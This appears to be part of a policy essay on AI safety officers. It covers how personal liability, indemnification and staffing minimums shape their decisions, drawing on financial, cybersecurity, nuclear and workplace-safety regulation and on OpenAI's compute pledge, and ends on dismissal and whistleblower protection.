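The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) seldom penalises the senior managers it investigates. According to figures it released, it closed 30 investigations of senior managers from January 2022, excluding two in which it dropped the relevant allegations along the way. Two of the 30 led to a fine or public censure, 28 led to no formal action, and none led to a ban. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* gives a similar count over a longer period, with 68 investigations opened since 2017 and two final notices.

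Enforcement may be picking up. The law firm Ashurst found that the FCA opened cases against seven senior managers, including three chief executives, between November 2024 and July 2025. The FCA's own figures, which cover only part of 2024, list just one case opened in that part of the year.

A second regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, brought the first case about reasonable steps. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. The regulator fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023 because he had not checked well enough that the supplier was ready. An AI safety officer could make the same mistake by accepting a product team's assurance that its safeguards work.

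The next case concerned Hunter, a bank chief executive who had at various times also done some or all of the work of the chief risk officer and chief financial officer. According to an article on the legal site JD Supra, cases over failures of systems and controls are hard to bring because such failures are unlikely to be one manager's responsibility.

Cases about honesty seem easier to prove. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes a trend of action against managers who fail to disclose important information to regulators. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban and a fine of about £1.1 million against Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, over a misleading letter about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. The regulator could check the letter against Staley's emails, but it would have no similar document for checking a judgment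 that a system was ready.

### When an officer will block a release

How much liability should an officer face? A simple model helps, though all its numbers are invented.

Let k be what the officer loses by blocking a release, for example through a smaller bonus or a damaged relationship with the chief executive. Let L be what the officer loses if the release goes ahead and harm follows, and let p be the chance of that harm. Approving the release costs the officer p × L on average, and blocking it costs k. So the officer blocks when

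p > k/L

If k is $50,000 and L is $500,000, the officer blocks only when the chance of harm is above 10%. Raising L to $5 million lowers the threshold to 1%.

Suppose a delay costs society $100 million in lost benefits, and the harm would cost $20 billion. Society should then want a delay whenever the chance of harm is above 0.5% ($100 million divided by $20 billion). The officer's threshold is also 0.5% when L is $10 million.

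| Loss from blocking (k) | Loss if harm follows (L) | Officer blocks above |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $500,000 | 10% |
| $50,000 | $5 million | 1% |
| $50,000 | $10 million | 0.5% |
| $50,000 | $50 million | 0.1% |
| $2,500 | $500,000 | 0.5% |

Too much liability can also make an officer block releases that would benefit society. If a model has a 0.3% chance of causing $20 billion in harm, the expected harm is $60 million. That is less than the $100 million cost of delay, so society is better off with the release. But an officer who is personally liable for $50 million expects to lose $150,000 by approving it, and so blocks it.

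The last row of the table is the most useful for someone designing the post. A company can get the right threshold with modest liability if the officer loses little by blocking. Protecting the officer's job and bonus lowers k without threatening anyone with financial ruin.

L is also smaller than the penalty in the statute, because the officer may never have to pay. If a $5 million penalty follows only one harmful release in ten, L is $500,000 and the threshold returns to 10%. The British record suggests this is a serious problem. An officer with $2 million in savings also cannot pay $5 million, so only a ban or prison can raise L much above what the officer owns.

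### Indemnification and insurance

A company that promises to cover an officer's losses reduces L, the amount the officer personally stands to lose. With L at $5 million, the threshold for blocking is 1%. If the company covers 90% of the loss, the officer bears $500,000 and the threshold rises to 10%. If an insurer instead pays everything above the first $250,000, the threshold rises to 20%. With full cover, the officer has no financial reason to block anything.

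Adam Smith argued in 1776 that limited liability drew people into ventures they would otherwise have avoided. *Outside options and risk attitude* (2025) formally proves that having a fallback makes people willing to take more risk.

Delaware law limits how far a company may indemnify its officers. A company may pay an officer's legal costs and damages if the officer acted in good faith, but in a suit brought on the company's own behalf it may generally pay only the costs. The company may also buy insurance for losses it could not cover itself, which weakens the restriction. Britain is stricter about fines. The FCA forbids firms to pay fines it has imposed on their employees, and forbids insurance against those fines.

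It makes sense for the company to pay for the officer's legal defence as the case goes along, because even an innocent officer can spend years and a great deal of money on lawyers, and to recover the money if a court finds that the officer acted dishonestly. But an officer who personally deserves a fine should pay at least part of it. The company can have fewer reservations about insuring the officer against pay lost by objecting. A guaranteed bonus, or a year's pay if the officer leaves after a dispute about a release, makes the officer more willing to object.

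### Not looking and not writing things down

In the model, the officer already knows p. In practice the officer chooses how hard to look, and liability that depends on what the officer knows can discourage looking hard.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability that would lead to the $20 billion harm. A thorough test would always catch the ability, but, including false alarms, 20% of tests would give a worrying result. An officer who sees a worrying result has to block the release, at a personal cost of $50,000, or face L of $5 million. Testing therefore costs the officer $10,000 on average (20% of $50,000). An officer who skips the test can plead ignorance if the harm occurs and loses only $100,000 in reputation. Skipping the test costs $5,000 on average (5% of $100,000), so the officer skips it.

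Society benefits from the test, which causes $20 million of delay on average and prevents $1 billion of harm. But raising L from $5 million to $50 million wouldn't persuade the officer to run it, because an officer who skips the test never faces L. A guaranteed penalty of $20,000 for skipping a required test would be enough to change the officer's choice.

Organisations do avoid inconvenient knowledge. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts in the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, while formal compliance continued. As a remedy, the paper proposes that AI developers document how they deal with risks, including the reasons for each trade-off.

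An officer may resist keeping written records, because a frank memo can become evidence for the prosecution. A lawyer's advice to telephone rather than write may protect the officer but make the company less safe. The rule should therefore make failure to keep a record a breach in itself, and accept a candid record of a reasonable decision as a defence.

The model also leaves out how the officer feels about risk. Someone who fears ruin will block at a lower threshold than k/L, and someone who badly wants the technology to succeed may block at a higher one. An officer with shares in the company loses more from a delay, which raises k, perhaps by far more than any bonus would.

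### Evidence from bankers

The best evidence that personal liability affects risk comes from nineteenth-century New England. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies banks there from 1867 to 1880, when managers could lose their own money if their bank failed. Before the states reformed marital property law, a wife's property generally came under her husband's control and his creditors could take it. The new laws protected her property, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect.

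Two bankers could run similar banks in the same town, and one could have much less personal liability because he had married a few years later, after a law reduced it. Banks whose managers married after such a law borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were greatest for the managers whose liability had fallen most.

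This is better evidence than a comparison of cautious and bold banks, because few people can have chosen when to marry based on how much risk they would take in lending ten years later. Bankers who married later may still have been younger or different in other ways. The delay in recognising losses suggests that liability can make people more honest about bad news, whereas the example of the skipped test suggested the opposite. The difference may be that a banker who hid a bad loan was still liable for it.

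The result applies only partly to AI. Those bankers chose the loans, owned part of the bank and often shared in its profits, which makes them more like an AI company's chief executive than its safety officer. They could also roughly estimate the losses they faced. The study supports the idea that people who decide on a risk take less of it when they can lose their own money, but it gives weaker support for fining someone who only reviews the decision.

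Studies of the modern British regime rely mostly on managers' opinions of it. According to Mondaq's summary, the trade body UK Finance surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and reported that banks had become more cautious about risk. In interviews described by Oxford Law Blogs (2024), some people said the regime had led to more conscientious decisions and clearer records, while others described managers who called in lawyers or avoided risk to protect themselves. Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, concluded that the regime was fit for purpose in principle but falling short in practice.

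None of this measures how much risk the banks took. Regulators also raised capital requirements during the same years, so even a clear fall in risk would be hard to attribute to personal liability. *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025) reports that the lack of enforcement appears to matter little except as a signal. Managers may care more about being investigated, or having their name on a document, than about the small chance of a fine.

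### Joe Sullivan at Uber

The security chiefs of technology companies are the closest thing to a precedent for AI safety officers. Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was then investigating an earlier theft of Uber's data, and in November 2016 Sullivan testified to the agency under oath about the company's security.

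Ten days later he learned that hackers had broken in again, copied data on about 57 million riders and drivers, and wanted money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers who report security flaws. The hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the FTC or its customers about the breach until November 2017, when a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, disclosed it and fired Sullivan.

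In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison. The judge gave him three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

Prosecutors charged Sullivan with hiding the theft from a regulator that was investigating the company's security. They did not charge him with failing to stop the hackers, though many security officers took the case as a warning that they could go to prison for being hacked. A safety officer who promptly reports that a model has escaped its controls runs no comparable risk.

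The worry about who takes the blame is more serious. Uber's chief executive at the time of the breach, Travis Kalanick, knew about the payment, and the judge asked at sentencing why prosecutors had not charged him as well. Uber avoided prosecution by admitting what had happened and cooperating, including in the case against Sullivan. A company that can avoid prosecution this way has a reason to help prosecute its own officer.

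### Timothy Brown at SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In December 2020 it disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates and used it to get into government agencies and large companies. The US government later linked the hackers to Russian intelligence.

In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and Timothy Brown, who had run its information security. It accused them of misleading investors by describing the company's security as better than they knew it to be. On its website, the company described strong passwords and careful control over who could use which systems, but internal messages and presentations described serious weaknesses. Brown said in one presentation that the company's critical assets were very vulnerable. The SEC asked for fines and for an order barring Brown from serving as an officer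 or director of a public company.

In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including every claim about what SolarWinds said after the attack, but let the fraud claim about the website statement go ahead against the company and Brown. Before that claim went to trial, the SEC dropped the whole case on November 20, 2025, with prejudice, meaning that the agency cannot bring the case again. Brown paid no fine and received no ban.

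The judge had found the claim strong enough to proceed, so the outcome does not mean that it was baseless. The SEC also said that its decision did not necessarily reflect its view of other cases. Brown still spent more than two years under a public accusation of fraud. In the model's terms, an officer can suffer a large part of L without losing a case.

Much of the evidence against him came from frank internal documents. A security chief could respond by writing fewer of them, or by making sure public statements match them. An AI company can encourage the second, better response by giving its safety officer the right to correct or veto any public claim about a model's safety. Without that right, it would be unfair to make the officer answer for a press release the marketing team wrote.

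### South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act

South Korea went further than the United States. Under its Serious Accidents Punishment Act, the person responsible for managing a business faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $700,000) if a worker dies because that person did not set up a proper safety system. The act took effect in January 2022 for workplaces with at least 50 employees and in January 2024 for those with at least five.

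The Act defines this person as whoever represents the business and has overall authority over it, or someone with equivalent responsibility for safety and health. Because of that "or", companies thought the chief executive might avoid personal liability if a chief safety officer counted as the equivalent person.

Many large companies created or upgraded such a post around the time the Act took effect. Hyundai Motor gave the title to the executive in charge of its domestic production. Unions complained that companies were hiring people to shield their chief executives. The timing is consistent with that, but the companies may simply have been responding to a law that punishes poor safety management. The Labour Ministry said in its guidance that an appointment would not automatically exempt the chief executive, and that much depended on whether the officer had the final say over safety staff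 and budgets.

In at least one prominent case, the appointment did protect the chief executive. An explosion at S-Oil's refinery in Ulsan killed a worker in May 2022. Prosecutors decided in 2023 that the chief executive was not the responsible person, because he had delegated safety entirely to the chief safety officer. They also decided that the safety officer had met the Act's requirements. So neither faced charges under the Act, although prosecutors charged the company and other staff under an older safety law.

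Courts have looked at who was really in charge. After a fire at the battery maker Aricell killed 23 workers in 2024, its chief executive argued that his son ran the business. The trial court rejected this in 2025 because the father still received reports and gave instructions on important matters, and it convicted them both. In December 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a one-year prison sentence for the head of a steelmaker in Haman where a falling metal plate had killed a subcontractor's employee. Neither company head had handed safety over to an officer as powerful as S-Oil's. No Supreme Court judgment seems to settle whether a real transfer of authority clears the chief executive.

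Few people convicted under the Act have gone to prison. South Korea's National Assembly Research Service found in August 2025 that courts had suspended the prison sentence in about 86% of convictions. The Act's effect on safety is hard to see. At workplaces with at least 50 employees and on larger construction projects, 256 people died in accidents in 2022, 244 in 2023 and 250 in 2024. Deaths might have been higher without the Act, but there is no sign in these figures that the threat of prison made Korean workplaces much safer.

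A country that wants to hold AI executives liable could make the chief executive responsible by default. The chief executive would escape liability only by proving that the safety officer controlled the safety budget, chose the safety staff and could stop a release without permission. A chief executive who wanted that protection would therefore have to give the safety officer those powers.

### Who should be liable

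Good candidates may turn down a post that carries a risk of prosecution. *Held to account*, a report by the investment fund trade body AIMA, found evidence that some future leaders in finance will refuse senior roles because of the accountability involved. The industry dislikes the rules and so has an interest in this finding, but the 2025 study of the British regime also reports concerns about recruitment and retention. AI companies may have more trouble filling such posts than banks do, because few people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, and most of them can earn as much in research, where they won't be sued.

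Personal liability is most likely to deter the candidates a company should want for the post. Someone who takes the duty seriously will worry more than someone who expects to approve whatever the chief executive wants and trusts the company to pay the lawyers. High pay can attract applicants, but the serious ones will still find the risk more frightening. A narrow definition of breach reassures them more, because a careful person can then be confident of avoiding one.

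Defensive behaviour is also a real drawback, but the public wants some of it. A manager who asks for written evidence before approving a launch is being both defensive and useful. Defensiveness does harm when the officer blocks safe models, as in the example with a 0.3% risk, or hires lawyers to write opinions that nobody can understand. Officers have less reason to do either when they are liable for skipping steps than when they are liable for bad outcomes.

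*Power Without Responsibility* (2024), by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, argues that fines on companies risk becoming a cost of doing business unless senior executives are individually accountable. The argument is particularly strong for AI, because California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny for a company with tens of billions in revenue. But it only shows that somebody should be liable, and the safety officer is often the wrong person.

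The chief executive is a better target for liability than the safety officer for most purposes. Chief executives decide how much money and time safety gets, can override the officer, and gain the most from a launch. If only the officer is liable, the chief executive can approve a risky model and leave the officer to face the consequences. Park's conviction shows that the head of a large company can be held liable even after delegating the work.

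But fines alone would have little effect on a rich chief executive. If an on-time launch raises the value of the chief executive's shares by $20 million, L would have to be $4 billion to bring the threshold down to 0.5%. A ban from running a company or a short prison sentence would be a more credible threat, though Korean experience suggests that courts will hesitate to impose prison sentences.

A workable rule would divide liability according to what each person controls. The officer would be liable for lying to a regulator or the board, hiding a test result, or deliberately skipping a required test. The chief executive would be liable for overriding an objection without recording a reason, withholding the resources for testing, or pressing the officer to keep quiet. Neither would be liable for an honest, documented judgment that turned out to be wrong. Under that rule, Sullivan would still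 have faced liability, but prosecutors would have had a clear reason to investigate Kalanick as well.

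## Setting minimum staff, budget and computing power

A chief executive can hardly be held accountable for withholding resources from safety work unless someone has decided how much that work needs. Anthropic leaves that judgment to its RSO. A set minimum replaces the judgment with a number that an auditor can check, but a company may be able to meet the minimum without making its models any safer.

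### What a minimum can count

A rule can set a minimum for staff, hours, money or computing power. The table gives an invented example of each and one way a company could follow its wording without serving its purpose.

| Minimum | Example | How to meet it on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 40 safety staff | Move the team that answers user complaints into the safety department |
| Share of staff | 5% of employees | Hire contractors for product work, so that they don't count as employees |
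| Hours per unit of work | 1,200 review hours per release | Log meetings as review, or combine two releases into one |
| Qualified people on duty | One qualified reviewer at all hours | Put someone on the rota who has no access to the test logs |
| Share of money | 10% of research spending | Count the spam filter as safety |
| Share of computing power | 20% of processor hours | Hand over old processors, or hours that nobody else wants |

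A company could meet a minimum for safety spending by defining "safety" broadly. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do harm and also easier to sell. If that training counts, a company could reach a minimum of 10% of research spending without paying for anything it wouldn't have bought anyway. The rule should therefore list the activities that count, such as testing for dangerous abilities, attacking the company's own safeguards and investigating incidents.

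A minimum for one resource also does little good if another is short. Ten reviewers without processor time can read old test results but can't run new tests.

### Licensed operators at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a minimum for qualified people on duty. Under 10 CFR 50.54(m), every shift at a nuclear plant needs a certain number of operators and senior operators, all of whom hold a federal licence. Only licensed people may work the controls, and only senior operators may direct them. The NRC varies the number with how many reactors are running and how many control rooms the plant has. These are some of the combinations:

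| Plant | Reactors running | Senior operators | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One reactor | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Two reactors, one control room | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Two reactors, two control rooms | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Three reactors, three control rooms | 3 | 4 | 6 |

While a reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room, and another licensed person must be at the controls.

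A year has 8,760 hours, so the plant must fill 35,040 hours of duty to keep four people on at all times. If each person works 1,600 hours a year, it needs about 22 licensed people. By the same arithmetic, an AI company needs five or six qualified people to keep one on duty around the clock, ready to stop a test that goes wrong. An officer and a deputy can't provide that cover unless they are on call at night.

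A shift can have enough qualified staff and still leave the control room without the people it needs. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes seven such lapses between 1992 and 1994. At the Hope Creek plant, the supervisor in charge left to check some equipment, thinking he had handed command to a colleague. The colleague thought the handover hadn't happened yet and left through a different exit. Nobody with a senior licence was in the room until the operators paged the colleague, who came back within three minutes. This is another example of the volunteer's dilemma, since each of the two qualified people relied on the other.

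At the Shearon Harris nuclear plant, both operators left the control room for about four minutes while the plant was at power. A senior operator and three unlicensed trainees stayed, so a headcount would have shown four people watching the reactor.

The lapses lasted from a few seconds to 22 minutes, and the NRC took action against companies and individual operators in some cases. It could do so because the rule states who must be where. An AI company could write a similarly precise rule for dangerous tests, such as requiring a qualified person to watch the live logs whenever an agent is attacking a practice network.

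The numbers themselves are harder to borrow, because the NRC published them in 1983 for the reactors of the time and has since had to deal with designs that may need fewer operators. It first allowed exemption requests, and *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests from the Nuclear Power Plant Licensed Operator* explains how NRC staff judge them. Under a newer licensing rule in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, certain plants instead submit a staffing plan that proposes the numbers, positions and qualifications of their operators. The plan must also explain how the shift can reach someone with engineering expertise when no procedure covers a situation. The NRC aims for a staffing level that suits the plant's design and its operators' workload.

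AI models change much faster than nuclear reactors, so a minimum fixed in law would probably be out of date within a year or two. A better approach is for the company to propose a plan and defend it. However, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can reject a reactor operator's plan, and most AI developers have no regulator with that power.

### Safety hours per employee in Germany

Germany sets a minimum number of hours. Employers there must appoint a company doctor and a workplace safety specialist, who may be outside contractors. In its current model regulation, DGUV Vorschrift 2, the accident insurers' association DGUV (2024) fixes how much time the two must spend on basic work in firms with more than 20 employees. The time depends on the industry's hazard group:

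| Hazard group | Hours per employee per year | Total for 2,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2.5 | 5,000 |
| II | 1.5 | 3,000 |
| III | 0.5 | 1,000 |

The doctor and the safety specialist share these hours, and each must get at least 20%. In a company with 2,000 employees in the lowest group, the specialist therefore gets between 200 and 800 hours a year, which is between an eighth and a half of a full-time post of 1,600 hours.

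The regulation makes it harder to meet the minimum only on paper. Travel time doesn't count, and the specialist can normally do no more than a third of the work remotely, and only after visiting the site. An insurer may raise that limit to half. The doctor and the specialist must report regularly on their work and give evidence of their training. A specialist who qualifies as a safety engineer usually needs an engineering degree, two years of practice and a special course.

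The fixed hours are only a base. The employer must also work out how much extra time its hazards require, take advice from the doctor and the specialist, and put the result in writing. DGUV Forum, the association's magazine, says people overlook the extra time when they claim that a company doctor has only "six minutes" for each employee (20% of half an hour). Medical check-ups are also added to the base and have no time limit.

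An AI developer could copy this combination by guaranteeing a base of review hours for every release and adding more for a model with new abilities. The number of employees is the wrong basis for setting those hours, though, because a dangerous AI model mostly threatens outsiders and a developer can release more models without hiring anyone. Headcount suits a German factory because its hazards mostly threaten the people who work there, so more workers mean more people to protect.

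### Full-time safety staff in China

Article 24 of the National People's Congress' *Work Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2021)* (2021) requires companies with more than 100 employees to have a safety management office or full-time safety staff. Smaller companies may use part-time staff. Mines, metal smelters, builders, transport companies and companies that handle hazardous substances need an office or full-time staff whatever their size. The threshold for other companies used to be 300 employees, according to *Amendments to the PRC Work Safety Law make responsibility and supervision*, a note by the law firm CMS on an earlier amendment.

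Article 24 doesn't specify how many safety staff a company needs. By its wording, a company with 101 employees and one with 50,000 could each comply with a single person, although rules for particular industries may demand more. But the law does require that person to work only on safety. Such a requirement would matter at an AI company. Anthropic's first two RSOs, for example, both held other senior posts.

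The law also requires certain companies to set aside funds that they may spend only on improving safety, and the finance ministry draws up the detailed rules. If a company spends too little, its decision-makers, its top managers or, in a private company, its investors are responsible for the consequences. Safety staff must have knowledge that matches the company's work, and in the most hazardous industries the regulator tests them.

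### Whether minimums reduce harm

It is hard to tell whether the nuclear rule prevented accidents. Every US plant had to comply by January 1984, when the industry was also making many other changes after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Hospitals are easier to study, because some have had to meet a minimum while similar ones have not, and all of them record patients' outcomes.

California has limited the number of patients per nurse since 2004. *The effect of a hospital nurse staffing mandate on patient health outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2012) compared hospitals that had to hire nurses because of the law with hospitals that already met the standard. Staffing improved in the first group, but patient safety did not improve relative to the second.

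A minimum nurse-to-patient ratio had a better result in the Australian state of Queensland, which introduced one in 27 public hospitals in 2016. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality, readmissions, and length of stay* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others. Deaths fell in the hospitals with the minimum, and the researchers estimated that it had prevented 145 deaths. The state chose which hospitals had the minimum, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the result.

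Nursing homes show how employers adapt to minimum staffing rules. In *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, Chen and Grabowski (2015) studied minimum nursing hours in California and Ohio. Total nursing hours per resident rose by about 5%. But an hour from an aide counted the same as an hour from a professional nurse, so homes shifted the mix towards aides. They also cut staff the rules didn't count, such as those who don't care for residents directly. Even so, inspectors found fewer severe violations.

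These studies give limited support for a staffing minimum at an AI company. A minimum can increase the kind of labour it counts, and sometimes improves safety. The nursing home findings are the clearest warning, because an AI company under a headcount rule could likewise hire inexperienced testers and cut the engineers who build their tools. Requiring a share of senior reviewers would help, but someone would have to define seniority in a field without licensing.

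### Data protection officers and "resources necessary"

By contrast, the European Union sets no minimum hours or staff for data protection officers. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public bodies, and companies that handle sensitive data or monitor people on a large scale, to appoint an officer who advises on the law and checks compliance. The employer must give the officer the "resources necessary" for the job. The officer may do other work as long as it creates no conflict of interest.

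An open standard like this suits both a town library and a global bank. But an officer who is short of time can't point to a numerical minimum that the employer has failed to meet, and has to argue with the person who sets the budget about what is necessary.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published a survey of data protection officers in *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). During 2023, 25 authorities questioned officers and organisations and analysed more than 17,000 replies. Most officers said they had the means to do the job. Most also reported regular training, clear tasks and no instructions from the employer on how to do their work. The board called the results encouraging but concluded that too many officers still lacked these conditions. The problems it listed included insufficient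 resources, insufficient expertise and a lack of independence, and it urged organisations to give officers time to keep their knowledge up to date.

These answers probably make the open standard look better than it is. Officers who do little will find they have enough time, and organisations that neglect the post seem less likely to fill in a regulator's questionnaire carefully. The board chose a different subject for its joint investigation in 2024, so this single survey can't show a trend.

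An open standard would be even weaker at an AI developer. A data protection officer can at least complain to a regulator that knows what other companies provide, whereas AI safety frameworks mostly leave such questions to the company. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "as appropriate" even for significant actions like pausing development.

A company that prefers the open standard can make it easier to check by having the officer send the board committee a written estimate each year of the people, money and computing power that the safety work needs. The committee would approve the estimate or record why it approved less. After an accident, an investigator could compare the request with what the officer received.

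### OpenAI's promise of computing power

The best-known minimum at an AI company was OpenAI's promise of computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the work over the next four years.

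The words "to date" fixed the amount in 2023. If a company has 100 units of computing power when it makes such a promise and 1,000 units three years later, it still owes the team only 20 units, or 2% of the total.

OpenAI seems not to have provided even the share of computing power it promised its Superalignment team. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024, and the company dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI never provided the promised share and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors.

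Later that summer OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the company. Under the new wording the share grows with the company, but it is no longer reserved for one team, so OpenAI could count safety work it was already doing on its products. If another department has used up the 20%, a researcher who can't get processors has no claim.

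A company that wants people to believe such a promise should settle in advance which work counts, what total the share is calculated from, what period it covers, and who reports the result. Measuring the share is fairly easy, because the software that assigns jobs to processors can record who ran each job and for how long, and an auditor could add up the hours from its logs. The auditor should also check when the safety team got its hours, since processor time that arrives after a launch can't be used to test the model beforehand.

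### Counts of safety staff

Published counts of safety staff are hard to compare because they include different kinds of staff. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of highly capable future AI and that only about 16 remained. His figures came from his own knowledge of the company and left out people who worked on the safety of current products. OpenAI could truthfully have reported a much larger number of "safety staff".

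In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some of this work directly concerns dangerous models, since good security makes them harder to steal. Reliability work usually means keeping a service running, which customers want anyway. It would be a mistake to count all 150 as people who judge whether a model is safe to release.

The move shows that a large developer can find many engineers quickly when it wants to. It could presumably move them back just as quickly before a big launch, which is when a staffing minimum would be most useful.

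A developer could make its published safety headcount more informative by separately counting those who make models safer during training, those who test finished models, and those who review the evidence and may object. The third number matters most for the safety officer, and it is likely to be the smallest.

### Tying reviewers to the pace of releases

The number of reviewers a company needs depends on how much there is to review. Suppose a company makes 24 releases a year and each needs 1,200 hours of review. It needs 18 reviewers, each working 1,600 hours a year, to cover the total of 28,800 hours. If it doubles its releases to 48, it needs 36 reviewers, or else each release gets only 600 hours.

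A rule that ties staff to releases forces the company to choose openly between hiring and slowing down. Without one, if releases double and staffing stays the same, the time for each review can halve without anyone deciding to cut it. When OpenAI put its safety teams under research in July 2026, it cited faster training and more frequent releases as a reason. Under a staffing rule, those changes would have entitled the safety teams to more reviewers.

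Hiring also takes time. Suppose the company doubles its pace in January but its new reviewers can't start until July. In the first six months it has 14,400 reviewer hours for 24 releases, so either each review gets 600 hours or 12 releases wait. A company that expects this delay has a strong reason to recruit before it speeds up.

The argument against the rule is that releases differ too much for a single minimum. A small update to an existing model may need two weeks of one person's time, while a new model with unfamiliar abilities could occupy a whole team for months. A flat 1,200 hours wastes effort on the small update and may be far too little for the new model. The company could also respond by making fewer, larger releases, which may be more dangerous because small steps let people notice a problem before the next model makes it worse.

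Setting different minimums for different kinds of release solves much of this problem. Suppose 4 of the 24 releases are new models that need 4,800 hours each, and the other 20 are updates that need 480 each. The total is still 28,800 hours and 18 reviewers. If the company now doubles only the updates, it needs 24 reviewers rather than 36. But the lower minimum for updates gives the company a reason to call a new model an update, so the safety officer should classify each release by its test results, not its name.

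A company can also meet an annual minimum and still have too few reviewers in a busy month. Eighteen reviewers supply about 2,400 hours a month, enough for two releases that need 1,200 hours each. If competitors' announcements push the company to launch four models in one month, each gets half the review time it needs. The nuclear rule avoids this by counting the people present on each shift. An AI company can get a similar result by checking the review hours before every launch and delaying any model that has had too few.

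Hours measure effort, and a reviewer can spend 1,200 of them reading the wrong files. Better software may also make some of the required hours unnecessary. An AI tool might search test logs in an afternoon when the rule requires three weeks of reading. The company should be able to lower its minimum if it publishes the reason and first tests the quicker method. For example, it could plant 20 known faults in old test files and compare how many the tool and the human reviewers find.

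Developers could set the minimum in their own safety frameworks, much as certain nuclear plants now propose their own staffing plans. A published number of hours, like a precisely worded duty for the officer, would carry legal weight under the state AI laws, and the company's lawyers would probably resist it. Legislators could require every large developer to publish and explain a number without choosing the number themselves.

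## Protecting the officer from dismissal and retaliation

Suppose a safety officer finds a worrying test result and objects to a launch, and two weeks later the chief executive dismisses the officer and appoints someone more agreeable. Employment in most of the United States is at will, which means an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid. So the officer has a remedy only if a law or contract protects what they did.

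A safety officer probably needs dismissal protection, which covers the holder of a particular post whether or not they have reported anything. Whistleblower law protects people in any job who report wrongdoing or danger, but an officer who says "The model needs three more weeks of testing" isn't accusing anyone of breaking the law, and may not be describing a danger serious enough for that law to cover. A company needs both kinds of protection, because dismissal protection for the officer doesn't cover the engineer who brought the officer the test result.

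### Reports made as part of the job

An officer who reports a violation may also lack whistleblower protection, because some American courts have held that employees who report problems as part of their job are not whistleblowers.

The best-known ruling is the Supreme Court's *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006). Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, wrote a memo saying that a sheriff's deputy had seriously misrepresented facts to obtain a search warrant, and claimed that his superiors punished him for it. The court held 5–4 that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. The ruling concerns the government as an employer, so it doesn't apply to a private AI company.

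Private employers have a similar defence under federal wage law, often called the manager rule. In *McKenzie v. Renberg's* (1996), a personnel director warned her company that it might be breaking the rules on overtime pay, and the company fired her. A federal appeals court held that the law did not protect her because she had only been doing her job. She would have had to step outside that role and take a position against the company. By that reasoning, a safety officer would have almost no protection, because warning the company is most of the job.

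Other courts and agencies have rejected the rule or limited it. The appeals court that covers California declined to adopt it in *Rosenfield v. GlobalTranz* (2015). That court asks instead whether the employer had fair notice that the employee was asserting legal rights. In 2010 the US Labor Department's review board decided that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects an internal auditor's reports even if making them is the auditor's job. The case most similar to an AI safety officer's situation may be *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems* (1984), about a quality inspector at a nuclear construction site. The court protected him, reasoning that a nuclear safety law would achieve little if contractors could dismiss inspectors for being thorough.

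| Source of protection | Does it cover reports made as part of the job? |
|---|---|
| First Amendment (government staff only) | No |
| Federal wage law, under *McKenzie* | Only if the employee steps outside the role |
| Federal wage law, in California | It can, depending on the facts |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Yes, according to the Labor Department's board |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Yes, expressly |
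| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Yes, expressly |
| SB 53's whistleblower section | It doesn't say |

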